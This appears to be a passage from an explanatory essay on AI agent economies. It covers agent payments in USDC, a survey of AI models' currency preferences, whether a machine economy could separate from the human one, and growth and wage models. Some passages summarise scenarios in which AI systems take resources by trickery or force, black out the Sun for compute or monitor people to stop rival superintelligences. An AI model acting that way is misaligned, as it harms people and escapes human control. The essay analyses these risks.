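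Ling and colleagues found that payments on Base form separate stars, each with many payers around one recipient. The 20 largest stars account for 93% of all payments. Recipients rarely buy anything from their payers, and the largest recipients share hardly any payers.

Genuine payments could also form this star pattern, as they would if many customers paid one shop. But the pattern gives little sign of a machine economy in which AI systems earn their income by selling to one another. Even the genuine purchases seem to be mostly software paying companies for services.

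### Which money AI models choose in a survey

In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American research organisation that studies Bitcoin, published *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, which tested what money 36 AI models would choose for themselves. Each model answered 28 scenarios about money. It answered each one nine times, three times at each of three levels of randomness, for a total of 9,072 responses across all models.

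No scenario suggested a currency, and the models answered in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories. "Fiat" means ordinary government currency, such as dollars or euros.

| Purpose of the money | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money | Units of compute or energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving for years | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Stating prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
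| Making payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Settling accounts | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| All responses | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% | 0.9% |

The remaining responses were for other assets or fit no category. Units of compute or energy came up 86 times, always as a way to state prices.

The institute reports that about 91% of classifiable responses preferred "digitally-native" money to fiat. That result depends on counting stablecoins as an alternative to fiat, although a typical stablecoin has value only because people can exchange it for dollars. Together, stablecoins and fiat make up 42% of all responses, not far behind Bitcoin. For payments, their share is 58%, compared with 36% for Bitcoin.

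The models also had nothing at stake, so one that recommended Bitcoin for savings would lose nothing if the price halved. Each model was instructed to act as an independent economic agent, which may have favoured money that works without a bank. Most real agents have an owner who can open a bank account for them.

The answers also varied widely by developer. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68% of the time on average, and OpenAI's chose it 26% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 chose it in 91.3% of its responses and GPT-5.2 in 18.3%. Changing the randomness of the responses made almost no difference, so the preferences probably come from training. Models learn from what people write, including many arguments about Bitcoin, and each developer trains them differently.

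The institute suggests that more capable models choose Bitcoin more often, because Bitcoin's share rose from 41% with Claude 3 Haiku to 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. But the newer Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 76.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was also an advanced model when the study came out. If the preference came from good reasoning about money, the best models from different companies should agree more than they do.

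The institute also has an interest in the result. It concludes that AI agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure, and one of the four researchers used to direct policy at BTC Inc, a Bitcoin company. This is a reason to be careful with its interpretation of the numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Who chooses the currency

In practice, 99.6% of the money in TRM's x402 data was USDC. But TRM looked at three blockchains where stablecoins are common, and none of them is Bitcoin's own network, so the data would not include Bitcoin payments that agents made there. The figure therefore doesn't show that the survey was wrong about what models would choose.

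More importantly, people chose the currency. Developers fill the agents' wallets with USDC, and nearly every seller in the catalogue that TRM examined asks for it. An agent in that position will pay in USDC whatever it would have preferred, so its payments are weak evidence of its preferences.

People also keep control of the money after an agent receives it. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), an article from an outlet that favours Bitcoin, points out that these payments depend on Circle, which can freeze USDC, and Coinbase, which controls Base. The owner can also limit an agent's spending by putting only $10 in its wallet. If the agent wastes the $10, the owner bears the loss. But Visa notes that the law doesn't yet settle whether the owner can recover it from the model's developer or the seller.

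The evidence from 2026 shows that dollars are convenient for agents whose owners already use dollars. Agents that owned their resources and chose their own terms might still use dollars, or they might keep a shared ledger and count in hours of compute. Today's payments aren't evidence for either, because the agents making them don't have that choice. These agents also depend on the human economy for the value of their money. If dollar prices doubled, $10 would buy half as many searches.

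## What it would mean for the machine economy to separate

The AI agents that spend USDC today work inside the human economy. If AI systems came to trade mainly with one another, the machine economy could gradually separate from the human one without anyone planning it. Separation can mean several things, though. For example, machines could stop depending on people but still affect them a great deal.

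### Economies as clusters of trade

An economy is a group of agents who trade with one another, and where to draw its boundary is partly a matter of choice. Someone who works for a carmaker in Lyon belongs to the carmaker's internal economy, the French economy and the world economy. On a map with a line between every pair of trading partners, thicker where they trade more, economies would show up as dense clusters with thinner links between them. Tariffs and wars can thin the links until one economy becomes two, and cheap shipping can merge two economies into one.

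AI could make some trades much cheaper to arrange than others. If somebody's time is worth £12 an hour, a minute spent approving a purchase costs 20p, so a deal that would gain them 5p isn't worth the trouble. Two AI systems that can agree terms for a tenth of a penny will make that deal, and perhaps millions like it. Trade among machines could then far outgrow trade between machines and people, even if nobody wanted to exclude people.

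A cluster that pulls away like this is an economic stratum if it meets two conditions. Its members trade far more with one another than with outsiders, and its economy can grow at its own speed. The share of a group's trade that crosses its boundary is a test of the first condition:

crossing share = *C*/(*I* + *C*)

where *I* is the value of trade inside the group and *C* is the value of its trade with outsiders.

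Suppose there are only four traders: a baker, a nurse, a data centre and a robot factory. AI systems run the data centre and the factory. The table shows their yearly trade in thousands of pounds.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and nurse | 90 | 90 |
| Baker and factory | 6 | 15 |
| Nurse and data centre | 4 | 10 |
| Data centre and factory | 5 | 975 |
| **People's crossing share** | 10% | 22% |
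| **Machines' crossing share** | 67% | 2.5% |

Machines now do nearly all their trade with each other, so people take no part in most of the economy. Yet to the baker and the nurse, the two economies seem to have grown closer, because they trade two and a half times as much with machines as before.

Large groups tend to have low crossing shares because most of the partners available to a member are other members. If the traders had done the same amount of business but ignored whether a partner was a person or a machine, about £18,000 would have crossed the boundary early on and about £186,000 later. The actual amounts were 55% and 13% of those figures, so group size explains only part of the change.

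A low crossing share also doesn't prove that machines could grow without people. Suppose every new data centre needs a safety inspection by a human engineer. The inspection might make up 0.1% of the cost, but if engineers can do only 1,000 a year, machines can't open more than 1,000 data centres a year. The machines would not meet the second condition until they could do the inspections themselves.

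It also matters whom a deal is for. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has agents to deal with it. If someone's assistant books a room through a hotel's agent, two machines make the deal, but they make it for the person who will stay there. If agents did all the shopping, records could show almost no trade between people and machines even though the economy existed entirely for people.

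*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output explodes while people lose control over it. People would still own and approve everything on paper, but agents can do far more work than people can check. If a company's agents write 1,000 contracts a day and its staff can read 10, the company becomes a party to 990 contracts a day that none of its staff has read. Having other AI systems check the contracts may give false confidence, because they can miss the same errors as the agents that wrote them.

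### Permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies machine economies in a way that doesn't depend only on trade. It uses "sandbox economy" for any set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. Such an economy can be emergent, meaning it grows up unplanned, or intentional. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the outside world affect each other.

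| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents simply join the existing economy | People and AI systems find it hard to deal with each other, so they rarely do |
| **Intentional** | A supervised agent market serves real customers | Developers test agents in a sealed market |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for a vast agent economy that is both accidental and permeable. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to ordinary businesses before anyone had time to react.

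The boundary between the human and machine economies can be more permeable in one direction than the other. If the machines in the four-trader example stopped dealing with people, the baker and the nurse would lose 22% of their trade, while the machines would lose only 2.5%. One economy can also affect the other without trading with it. If the robot factory buys up most of the local electricity, the nurse's bill goes up even if she has never dealt with the factory.

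A completely sealed machine economy would be useless to people, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, so the practical choice is how much exchange to allow between it and the human economy. They add that no single actor can make this choice. If nine out of ten banks refuse to open accounts for AI agents, the tenth can take all of that business, which gives the other nine a reason to start opening accounts too.

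There is some evidence that machine economies can emerge unplanned. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents needed energy to keep running and had limited resources, but had no instructions about economics. The agents produced things, exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over opportunities. However, the experimenters built the scarcity and the chances to produce into the environment. The results show that trade can arise without economic instructions, but they don't show that it would separate from the human economy.

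Others want to separate agents from human institutions. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using blockchains so that agents no longer need people to open bank accounts, sign contracts or process payments. It argues that agents that depend on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants". The proposal would free agents from banks more than from the human economy, since they would still need to get electricity and chips from somebody.

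### Governing the boundary

Tomašev and colleagues would use design for the opposite purpose, to limit the damage that agents can do outside their own markets. One proposal is to give agents a separate currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold tokens worth £1 billion, and only £10 million worth can be exchanged each day. If a software fault makes every agent try to sell at once, the price of the tokens may collapse, but officials will have time to stop the exchange before much ordinary money has moved. The limit wouldn't protect a company that held £50 million of tokens, though, because its tokens would still lose their value.

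A separate currency could also keep inequality among people from carrying over into the machine economy. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of tokens for their agents to use in bidding for shared resources such as compute. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover tokens to their own. The scheme works only if rich users can't buy more tokens, and the researchers admit that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly.

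Agents act too quickly for people to watch every deal, so supervision would have three levels. Automated overseers would enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. A second set could temporarily freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts would judge only the hardest cases. This would require records that nobody could alter and overseers that don't share the blind spots of the agents they oversee.

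Agents would carry digital credentials. A marketplace might sign a certificate that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before buying. Regulators could revoke credentials and might forbid anyone to trade with unregistered agents. For schemes meant to benefit people, such as a basic income paid in tokens, the person behind an agent might have to prove that they were a unique human.

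If a group of agents caused harm together, courts might not be able to tell which agent was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the law hold the whole group responsible as a single entity, as it does a company. They also want small trials first, such as letting agents manage a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A trial could reveal faults in the rules, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the tenth bank, because everyone in a trial has agreed to take part.

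### An economy that runs without people

The economist Anton Korinek has a simple model of how machines could do without people. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both use up goods to maintain themselves and to increase in number. People need food, for example, and machines need electricity. Total output is

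*Y* = *F*(*A<sup>h</sup>L<sup>h</sup>*, *A<sup>m</sup>L<sup>m</sup>*, *T*)

where *L<sup>h</sup>* and *L<sup>m</sup>* are the labour of humans and machines, *A<sup>h</sup>* and *A<sup>m</sup>* are how productive each kind of labour is, and *T* is something that nobody can make more of, such as land. People and machines between them use up everything the economy produces.

Suppose there are no people, and *N* robots on a fixed amount of land produce 30√*N* units of goods a year. Each robot needs 3 units for power, repairs and eventual replacement. With 25 robots, output is 150 and upkeep takes 75, which leaves 75 for building more robots. With 100 robots, output is 300 and upkeep takes all of it. The economy can then carry on indefinitely, with machines doing all the work and using all the goods. Korinek describes it as an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines", and points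 out that the machines wouldn't have to be conscious.

The result depends on robots being able to produce without any human labour. If even one essential job needed a person, output would be zero without people. With transformative AI no such job would remain, so a machine economy that needs no people is possible almost by definition, but whether one would arise depends on who controls the resources. Machines might acquire these by trading and saving, or by trickery or force.

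This machine economy would need no trade with people, but it would be highly permeable to the human economy as long as both used the same land and energy. Korinek thinks the danger to humanity would come from the scarcity of such resources. One remedy he lists is a "human reservation", under which people would hold property they could not freely sell.

An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business summarises two versions of the scenario from a paper by Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. In one, superintelligent machines separate entirely from humanity. In the other, the richest people use technology to enhance themselves until they are effectively another species. The separation would then be between two groups of people, and those on the machine side would have human ancestors and perhaps human relatives.

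Korinek regards companies such as Google and Facebook as early examples of artificial agents, and estimated that their part of the economy had been growing by at least 10% a year while the human part barely grew. This is weak evidence of separation, because those companies earn most of their money from advertisers who want to sell things to people, and so depend heavily on the human economy.

### Economics 2.0

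Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) imagines a machine economy that people can't join. In the 2070s, better methods of allocating resources, called Economics 2.0, have made capitalism obsolete. A character called Sirhan says that retraining for Economics 2.0 would be about as hard as retraining as a seagull. He explains that a person could take full advantage of it only with additions to the mind that would replace their stream of consciousness with a log of bids and requests. That would make them very efficient, but they would no longer be a conscious human being.

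Money still exists under Economics 2.0, but in the novel it has become "quantized originality", meaning whatever lets one thinking being outmanoeuvre another. The human refugees on Saturn still use ordinary money. Their society is richer than any in history, and food, housing and even monster trucks are free, but a guide for new arrivals calls it a "poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. The guide also describes signing financial contracts with anyone who runs Economics 2.0 as legal but stupid.

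The refugees hardly trade with the machine economy, but it still affects them. Self-directed companies send bailiffs to Saturn to pursue a debtor. The machines have dismantled most of the inner planets to build computers, which block so much sunlight that plants on Earth are dying. One character runs for office on a plan to evacuate everyone from the solar system. By the measures above, Stross's machine economy has a tiny crossing share but is very permeable.

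Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, reads the book as a dystopia in which joining the new economy is suicidal for humans. He also writes that energy and computing power are no longer scarce in it. That seems hard to reconcile with the plot, because machines with plenty of both would have little reason to take planets apart.

The novel's weakest step is its inference that people can't take part in this economy because they can't understand it. Few people understand high-speed share trading, but many benefit from it through a pension fund. Sirhan answers that an ordinary human couldn't even know how to invest. A trustworthy AI adviser could solve that problem, so people would be excluded only if no such adviser existed.

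*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an online post, recommends Stross's novel because it works out how politics and economics might change together over decades of AI progress, though a novel isn't evidence about what will happen. The post notes that Stross wasn't trying to bring about a political outcome, which removes one source of bias, but that he had to tell a story people could follow.

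### The argument for complete separation

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, predicts a much gentler ending. It argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would leave the human economy so completely that future people might feel it had "never happened". People would go back to crafts, care, farming and trade with one another. The argument has three main premises:

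1. A superintelligence would value different resources from the ones people value.
2. Value that flows into its economy would not come back in a form that people recognise.
3. It could get what it needs more cheaply away from Earth.

To support the first premise, the author imagines resources such as "hyperwaffles", which people couldn't understand any more than a medieval peasant could understand blockchain mining. The author adds that more intelligent beings generally value different things, as people value money and love while bacteria "value" carbon. But people still need carbon, and as a commenter objected, satisfying people's higher wants has taken vast amounts of farming and mining. A superintelligence that wanted hyperwaffles might likewise need a great deal of ordinary energy and metal to make them.

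The second premise fits badly with the first. If a superintelligence didn't want what people have, nothing of theirs would flow to it. If it wanted their electricity, it could buy it, which would be trade, or take it, which would leave the human economy with less. Another comment made the same objection, that a one-way flow of resources people need isn't isolation. The author agreed that this would be competition, but thought it unlikely because such resources are abundant in space.

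So the argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a ton of metal costs £1,000 to mine on Earth and £100 to mine from asteroids, but asteroid mining requires a fleet of spacecraft costing £1 billion. The fleet pays for itself after about 1.1 million tons, so a machine economy that expected to need billions of tons would build it. However, it would have to build the fleet from materials on Earth. Even with cheaper metal available in space, the machines would also gain by mining the Earth's metal if each ton were worth £5,000 to them.

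The author replies that fighting people for resources would take more effort than fetching the same materials from elsewhere, and that Earth has only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass and energy. That figure is about right, but nearly all the rest is in the Sun. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, and about half the mass of the four rocky ones. A commenter doubts that humans could put up much of a fight if a superintelligence tried to take their resources. The author answers that Earth need only be slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time". But a delay falls short of the stable equilibrium the author promised in the post.

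The most serious objection concerns the period before any separation. One reader suggested that a superintelligence might block out the Sun for a year or ten to gain computing power, and only then learn that it didn't need to. The author conceded that separation describes only where things might end up, that the transition would be "extremely dangerous", and that nothing guarantees people would survive it. The author also agreed that it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all, but expected somebody to create one by accident.

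Another reader asked whether the superintelligence would have to stop people from building a rival. The author thought it would interfere only if people tried to make new superintelligences that stayed in the human economy, and that the two sides should agree on rules beforehand. But companies and governments would have strong reasons to try, so the superintelligence would have to monitor them. The author also expected it to share occasional cures or help in disasters, because this would take little effort and reduce the danger from desperate people. Both the monitoring and the help would make it hard for people to forget the superintelligence.

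The author concludes that trying to keep a superintelligence in the human economy is the greatest danger, because it would force the machine to compete for things people need. This advice depends on the three premises. If a superintelligence would want the Earth's energy anyway, releasing it would remove a safeguard and gain nothing. The author says the model fails if resources are short early on, if people have something irreplaceable that machines lack, or if the machine's goals require using up what people value. An early shortage is likely, since any machine economy would start on Earth with chips and power stations from the human economy.

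### What holds economies together

Economies stay joined partly because everyone gains from a larger market. A village of a hundred people can't keep a heart surgeon busy, but a city can. Larger markets also spread fixed costs over more buyers. Suppose it costs £1 billion to design a chip, and machines would buy 99 million of them and people 1 million. If they share a design, it adds £10 to the cost of each chip. If each economy pays for its own design, it adds £10.10 to each chip the machines buy and £1,000 to each chip people buy.

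Transformative AI would therefore weaken this bond only on the machines' side. As the machine economy grew, it would gain less from sharing a market with people, while people would gain more from staying in. Machines might still find it worthwhile to deal with people if doing so took very few resources. Rothschild and colleagues expect AI to make communication between consumers and businesses easier, for example by sparing people from explaining their finances to each new tax adviser. Whether the economies separate would depend on whether dealing with people becomes easier for machines as fast as dealing with each other does.

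The two economies are also linked if people own the machines, because the owners can have the profits paid out and spend them, however little the machines need human customers. Ownership could weaken in practice while staying the same in law. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of a newsletter that machines write and send to subscribers. With automatic payments and self-executing contracts, such a business could run indefinitely with nobody overseeing it. It would still have a legal owner, but if the owner died or lost interest, the machines could go on earning money and spending it among themselves.

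Law connects the human and machine economies through courts, taxes and registration. AI agents that could enforce promises by reading one another's code would need courts less, and agents that moved money without banks would be harder to tax. But data centres are large buildings in particular countries, and governments can inspect them or cut off their electricity. Transformative AI would weaken legal control of the machine economy mainly if machines could resist the people enforcing the law, or if governments competed for machines by offering lax rules.

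Shared resources would be the hardest link to break, because a machine economy that bought nothing from people and sold them nothing would still compete with them for land, energy and materials. More machines would increase this competition, and only a move into space would ease it.

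## Trade, wages and interest between economies growing at different speeds

The machine economy could become far larger than the human one just by growing faster, whether or not the two ever separated. Suppose the human economy starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while the machine economy starts at 1 and doubles each year. After ten years, the human economy would be about 134 and the machine economy 1,024.

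| Year | Human economy | Machine economy | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 7 | 123 | 128 | 49% |
| 10 | 134 | 1,024 | 12% |
| 20 | 181 | 1,048,576 | 0.02% |

The machine economy catches up with the human economy after about seven years. After 20 years, people have almost none of the total, but their own economy is 81% larger than at the start. So people can get richer while their share shrinks, as long as the machines don't make human work worth much less or the things people need much more expensive.

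*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual human-TAI economy" of this kind, in which AI systems control their own income, respect human property and build up capital alongside people. The human share tends to zero. Inequality among people might decline, because machines would own most of the capital. But like Korinek, Growiec and colleagues warn of conflict over energy, land and minerals.

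Those resources also limit how long the doubling can last. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. If the machine economy began with 1% of humanity's present energy use and its use doubled every year, it would need all that sunlight after about 19 years. It would then have to use less energy per unit of output, move into space or slow down.

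They also calculate how much fixed resources would slow an automated economy. If 5% of income always goes to land and other natural resources, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. With progress of 1% a year, the machine economy would grow by 20% a year and take about 30 years to catch up with the human one.

### Hanson's growth argument

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that growth could be even faster than a doubling every year. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three eras. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and world output since the Industrial Revolution about every 15 years. Each change of era made growth roughly 60 to 250 times faster. He writes that if another change follows the same pattern, the economy will double in between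 a week and a month. His figures imply slower growth, with a doubling time between about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) and three months (15 years divided by 60).

Two earlier changes are very little evidence for a third, and the oldest figures are rough estimates, as Hanson acknowledges. But he also has an economic reason to think machines could cause the next one. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a technology that replaced human labour would affect nearly everything. Cheaper manufacturing alone could not, because manufacturing is a small part of the economy.

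Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turns this reason into a model, in which

growth rate = (*g* + *hn* + *cp*) / (1 − *k* − *c*)

Here *g* is the rate of general technological progress, *n* is population growth and *p* is how fast computers get cheaper. The weights *h*, *c* and *k* measure how much human labour, computers and other capital matter in production.

He takes *g* as 1% and *n* as 1.5%, and assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%. At first *h* is 0.25, *c* is 0.02 and *k* is 0.5, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines can do human jobs, the weight on labour moves to computers, so *h* becomes 0 and *c* becomes 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If jobs with a total weight of 0.05 remain exclusively human, doubling takes 27 months.

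The same falling prices reduce wages. Suppose a machine that can do somebody's job costs £1,000, the interest rate is 5%, and the machine will be worth £700 after a year. Using it for the year costs £350 (£50 in interest and £300 in lost value), so an employer won't pay a person more than that for the same work. A year later a new machine costs £700, and if it loses value at the same rate, the most an employer will pay is £245. People in this model get richer only if they own enough of the capital.

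### An economy of brain emulations

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of a fast machine economy beside a slow human one. The machine economy's workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. An employer can train one em and copy it a million times.

Copying ems drives their wages down. If an em costs £1 an hour to run and earns £10, somebody can profit by making another copy, and the copies will multiply until wages fall close to the running cost. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs as ems, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Ems would be poor in that sense, but they wouldn't go hungry, and they would spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds.

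The em economy doubles every few weeks. That would not seem fast to an em, because a typical one runs at 1,000 times human speed and experiences a month as about 82 years. A human would see an economy that doubled every month grow 4,096-fold in a year. The em era might last only a year or two before something replaced it.

Ordinary humans can't earn wages in this economy. Hanson suggests that billions of robots with bodies a few millimetres tall could live in a space the size of a skyscraper and pay rents that few humans could afford. Humans would therefore live far from the em cities and rely mostly on investment income. Their total wealth rises fast, even though their share of all wealth falls. If £10,000 of savings grew as quickly as an economy that doubled every month, it would become about £41 million in a year. Someone with no savings would still have nothing, so Hanson advises people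 not to depend on wages. Econlib (2016), in a critical review, calls it bizarre to describe comfortable retirees as "marginalized". Their comfort depends on whether ems continue to respect human property.

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability. AI has since advanced much further by other routes, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His claims about emulations' families and religions may therefore have little to do with the machines people build. His argument about wages is more likely to apply, since it requires only that capable workers be cheap to copy.

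### Comparative advantage

A common reply to such forecasts is that people will always have something to sell. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or cook 30 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 3 meals. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up two reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a third of a report. Economists say the person has a *comparative advantage* in cooking. If they trade one meal for one report, a person who cooks for an hour gets three reports instead of one, and the machine gets three meals for three reports instead of giving up six to cook them itself.

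The argument shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the person earns a living. A meal can trade for at most two reports, so an hour of the person's cooking is worth at most six reports, or a tenth of an hour of the machine's time. If machine time costs £100 an hour, the person can earn up to £10 an hour. If building more machines lowers that cost to £1, the person can earn at most 10p an hour, even though the comparative advantage is unchanged. Barnett (2025) makes this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* and adds that anybody can find a job if they will accept an arbitrarily low wage.

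Whether an hourly wage of 10p is enough depends on what else is scarce. A machine now cooks a meal for about 3p, so an hour's wages still pay to have three meals cooked. But if the ingredients for each meal cost £1, because growing them takes land and energy that machines can't make cheaper, the person can't afford to eat.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo works out the case in which only compute and people are scarce. In the earlier example based on his model, an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of compute and an hour of nursing takes 500. Suppose each unit of output needs one hour of both. An economy without workers then uses 550 units of compute for each unit of output. If a person does an hour of nursing, 500 units of compute become available for other work. Total output is therefore

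*Y* = (*Q* + 50*B* + 500*N*) / 550

where *Q* is the amount of compute, and *B* and *N* are the hours of bookkeeping and nursing that people do. Economists call this *linear* in compute and labour, because the contributions simply add up. Before machines could nurse, output could never exceed the hours of nursing that people did, however much compute there was.

In a competitive market people earn what they add to output. An hour of nursing adds 500/550, or 0.91 units of output, and an hour of bookkeeping adds 0.09. Neither wage depends on *Q*. With 55,000 units of compute and 11 hours of human nursing, output is 110 and the nurses earn 10, or 9% of it. If compute grows a thousandfold, output rises to 100,010 and the nurses still earn 10, or 0.01% of output.

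Restrepo proves that output eventually takes this form whenever every job is essential to growth, however the jobs fit together. Machines would do some nursing, for example, even though people have the comparative advantage in it, because people can supply only so many hours and a growing economy would soon need more. The machines' costs would then set the price of all nursing. People might keep for themselves some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as live performance or hospitality. These jobs would pay less than the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, since otherwise somebody would automate them.

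Workers as a group don't lose in this model, because an hour of nursing and an hour of bookkeeping together earn one unit of output, which is what the two workers could have produced without computers. But individuals can lose a lot. If better software cuts the compute needed for nursing from 500 units to 50, the hourly wage for nursing falls from 0.91 to 0.5, while the wage for bookkeeping rises to 0.5. The nursing wage may fall suddenly if compute is plentiful and only the software was missing, or gradually if the software exists but there isn't yet enough compute to run it.

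*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms: a worker with the same abilities as an AI saves the firm exactly the cost of one machine. People who coordinate much better than AI can earn more, even if the AI far exceeds them in every other skill. In one example, human coordinators stay employed by moving into teams of AIs while other people leave work, although wages fall for both groups. But the example assumes that the AI's coordination skill stays fixed while its other abilities triple. Dai's argument that copies of one AI would coordinate almost effortlessly is a reason to doubt this.

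### When machines compete for land and tools

Restrepo argues that workers can't lose as a group because they could always set up a zone without AI and work as they did before. He accepts that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to outbid machines for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise. That would help a worker who owned land but not one who rented.

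Barnett uses a standard model in which output is

*Y* = *A* × *L<sup>a</sup>* × *K<sup>b</sup>* × *W<sup>c</sup>*

where *A* is technology, *L* is labour by people and machines, *K* is other capital, *W* is land, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. If machines multiply the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%, because each worker has hardly any equipment. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only 29%, and technology that is 41% better makes up for that.

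Wages therefore depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset scarcity. Barnett expects it to do so for years after AGI arrives, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup> in 30,000 years, which he considers physically implausible. When progress slows, more machines on the same land will push wages towards what it costs to run a machine, which may be less than it costs to feed a person. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

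In the model, land's share of income stays constant by assumption. If machine-made goods are a poor substitute for land, land's share will rise towards 100%, as in the earlier table on spending, and wages will fall much further.

Wages can also fall because machines draw investment away from human workers. Trammell and Korinek call technology with this effect "labor-depleting". Suppose a worker with £100,000 of tools produces £20,000 a year. Half of that is the worker's wage, and the other half gives the owner of the tools a return of 10%. Then robots that work on their own, and do none of this worker's job, start to earn 20%. Investors will put money into robots instead of replacing worn-out tools, until the remaining tools also earn 20%. If output varies with the square root of the amount of tools, this happens when the worker has £25,000 of tools left. Output is then £10,000, and the wage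 has halved to £5,000.

At a return of 100%, the worker would have only £1,000 of tools and earn £1,000 a year. A fast machine economy could therefore impoverish a slow human one just by offering investors higher returns. Better technology for people could offset this, but in the example it would have to improve as fast as the robots' returns rose.

### Whether superintelligent sellers would be useless

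Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that trade with very capable AI agents might not benefit people at all. In their model, a fixed amount of money passes from buyers to sellers in repeated rounds. Each agent spends a constant fraction of its money with each seller and tries to maximise its average benefit over an infinite future.

With two agents, let people spend a fraction *p* of their money on machines' products, and let machines spend a fraction *q* of theirs on people's. People get a benefit of *a* from each dollar they spend among themselves and *b* from each dollar they spend on machines. In the long run they hold *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money, so their benefit in each round is

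*V* = *q*(*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*) / (*p* + *q*)

Suppose machines spend everything on people's products (*q* = 1), *a* is 10 and *b* is 15. If people buy nothing from machines, they end up with all the money and get 10 in each round. If they buy everything from machines, they get 15 for each dollar but hold only half the money, so they get 7.5. The machines' products have to be at least twice as good for people to gain from buying them. Machines face the same calculation about people's products, so there is no trade in equilibrium unless both sides at least double their benefit by trading.

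The title refers to a case with two powerful agents and two weaker ones. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from a powerful agent than from a weaker one, so the powerful agents never buy from the weaker ones. If people, as the weaker agents, spent 10% of their remaining money on machines each round and never got any back, they would have 12% left after 20 rounds and eventually nothing. People in this model do best to buy nothing from machines, so the machines are useless to them.

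This conclusion depends on several assumptions that seem unrealistic:

- **Prices never adjust.** Suppose a person charges £3 for a meal and a report costs £1. The machine won't buy the meal, because it can cook one itself by giving up two reports, worth £2. As money drains out of the human economy, the person has to charge less, and below £2 the machine will buy. The model fixes the benefit of each dollar forever, which rules out comparative advantage.
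- **The amount of money is fixed.** Money can't grow with output, and people have no investment income from machines that would bring back what they spend.
- **Spending habits never change.** People can't buy an important medicine once and then stop.
- **The present doesn't matter.** Suppose people value a benefit in the next round at 0.9 of the same benefit now. A dollar that circulates among them is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, or 100 in total. They would gladly lose that dollar for a machine's product with a benefit of more than 100, which is only ten times as good as their own. A superintelligence might easily manage that.

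Cai and colleagues propose studying different types of goods, a growing money supply and less patient agents, so their result is weak evidence that people would gain nothing from trade. But the model does include a real constraint. People can't keep buying from machines indefinitely unless they have something machines will buy or own assets that pay them an income.

### How a 100% return can be worth 10%

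People can get an income from the machine economy by lending to it. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, the interest rate equals the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If each builds one, the return is 100%. But that return is in machines, and people also want other goods, such as bread and houses.

Suppose an hour of compute costs £1, and somebody lends 100 hours and gets back 200 a year later. If compute has lost 45% of its value relative to human goods, each hour is now worth 55p and the whole repayment is worth £110. The return in human goods is

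(1 + 100%) × (1 − 45%) − 1 = 10%

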